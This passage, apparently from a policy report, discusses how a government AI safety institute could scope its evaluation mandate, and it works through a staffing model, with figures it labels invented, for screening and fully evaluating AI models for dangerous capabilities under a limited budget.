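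If ten public models predict viral traits equally well, the rule could leave out all ten because any of them could be replaced by another. Listing one more would not make anyone safer, but the institute still needs to know what these models can do. It should fully evaluate one as a representative of the group and look at the others only if they improve on it.

Someone still has to choose which harms a technology-neutral rule covers. The government dropped bias from AISI's priorities in 2025, and a future government might add or remove other harms. The mandate could let staff spend a small share of their time, perhaps 5%, on serious dangers it doesn't name.

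The word "model" suggests a single product with one developer and a release date. Meyers and colleagues criticise the AI Act for assuming a simple chain from model developer to product maker to user. Real products may combine several companies' models, and the Act barely mentions the platforms that host thousands of models. The candidate rule has a milder version of this problem, because it covers a model with common tools but leaves unclear who would supply information about a group of agents from five companies. A hosting platform might have more information about the group than any of the developers, so the institute should be free to ask the platform or the developers.

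### How much staff time the rule needs

The following figures are invented. Suppose that 200 models are in scope in a year and ten of them are dangerous. Screening flags 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The expected number of full evaluations is

0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 190 = 9 + 9.5 = 18.5

If a screening takes one staff-week and a full evaluation takes 20, the year's work comes to

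200 × 1 + 18.5 × 20 = 570 staff-weeks

That is about 12 people working full-time. They would evaluate nine of the ten dangerous models, and screening would miss the other.

Now suppose that the institute has only 500 staff-weeks. It could save time in several ways:

| Approach | Models screened | Full evaluations | Dangerous models evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough staff (570 staff-weeks) | 200 | 18.5 | 9 |
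| Screen all 200, then evaluate flagged models at random until time runs out | 200 | 15 | 7.3 |
| Screen a random selection and evaluate every model flagged | 175 | 16.2 | 7.9 |
| Skip the 35 least worrying models, if none is dangerous | 165 | 16.8 | 9 |

Screening all 200 models gives the worst result here because the institute spends resources flagging models that it never evaluates. Screening fewer is better, even if the institute picks them at random.

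Good monitoring is better still. If analysts can pick out 35 models that are almost certainly harmless, the institute may lose nothing by excluding them. Even if one of those 35 is dangerous, the institute would evaluate an average of 8.1 dangerous models, more than with either random method. It could also start with the flagged models that have the highest scores and the worst possible harms, instead of choosing among them at random.

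The institute could also shorten each full evaluation from 20 staff-weeks to about 16. This would fit the budget and keep all 18.5 evaluations, but it would work only if the shorter tests still found the danger. Hiring one or two more people would be safer. The budget is short by 70 staff-weeks, about a year and a half of one person's work, and under the random methods this shortfall leaves one or two more dangerous models unevaluated.

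The total depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If screening wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models instead of 5%, the institute would need 28 full evaluations and 760 staff-weeks. The rate could easily be that high for biology, because its quick tests are less reliable.

The sum also leaves out checks on the screening itself. About 181 models pass the screen, and one of them is dangerous. Fully evaluating five of these at random would take another 100 staff-weeks and have less than a 3% chance of finding the dangerous one. The institute would do better to choose most of the five from models that only just passed, and one or two at random in case the screen has a flaw nobody suspects.

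Each evaluation also needs staff with the right expertise. If six of the flagged models are biological, evaluating them takes 120 staff-weeks from people who understand biology. An institute with 500 staff-weeks in total but only 60 from biologists could evaluate just three of them, even if its hacking experts had time to spare.
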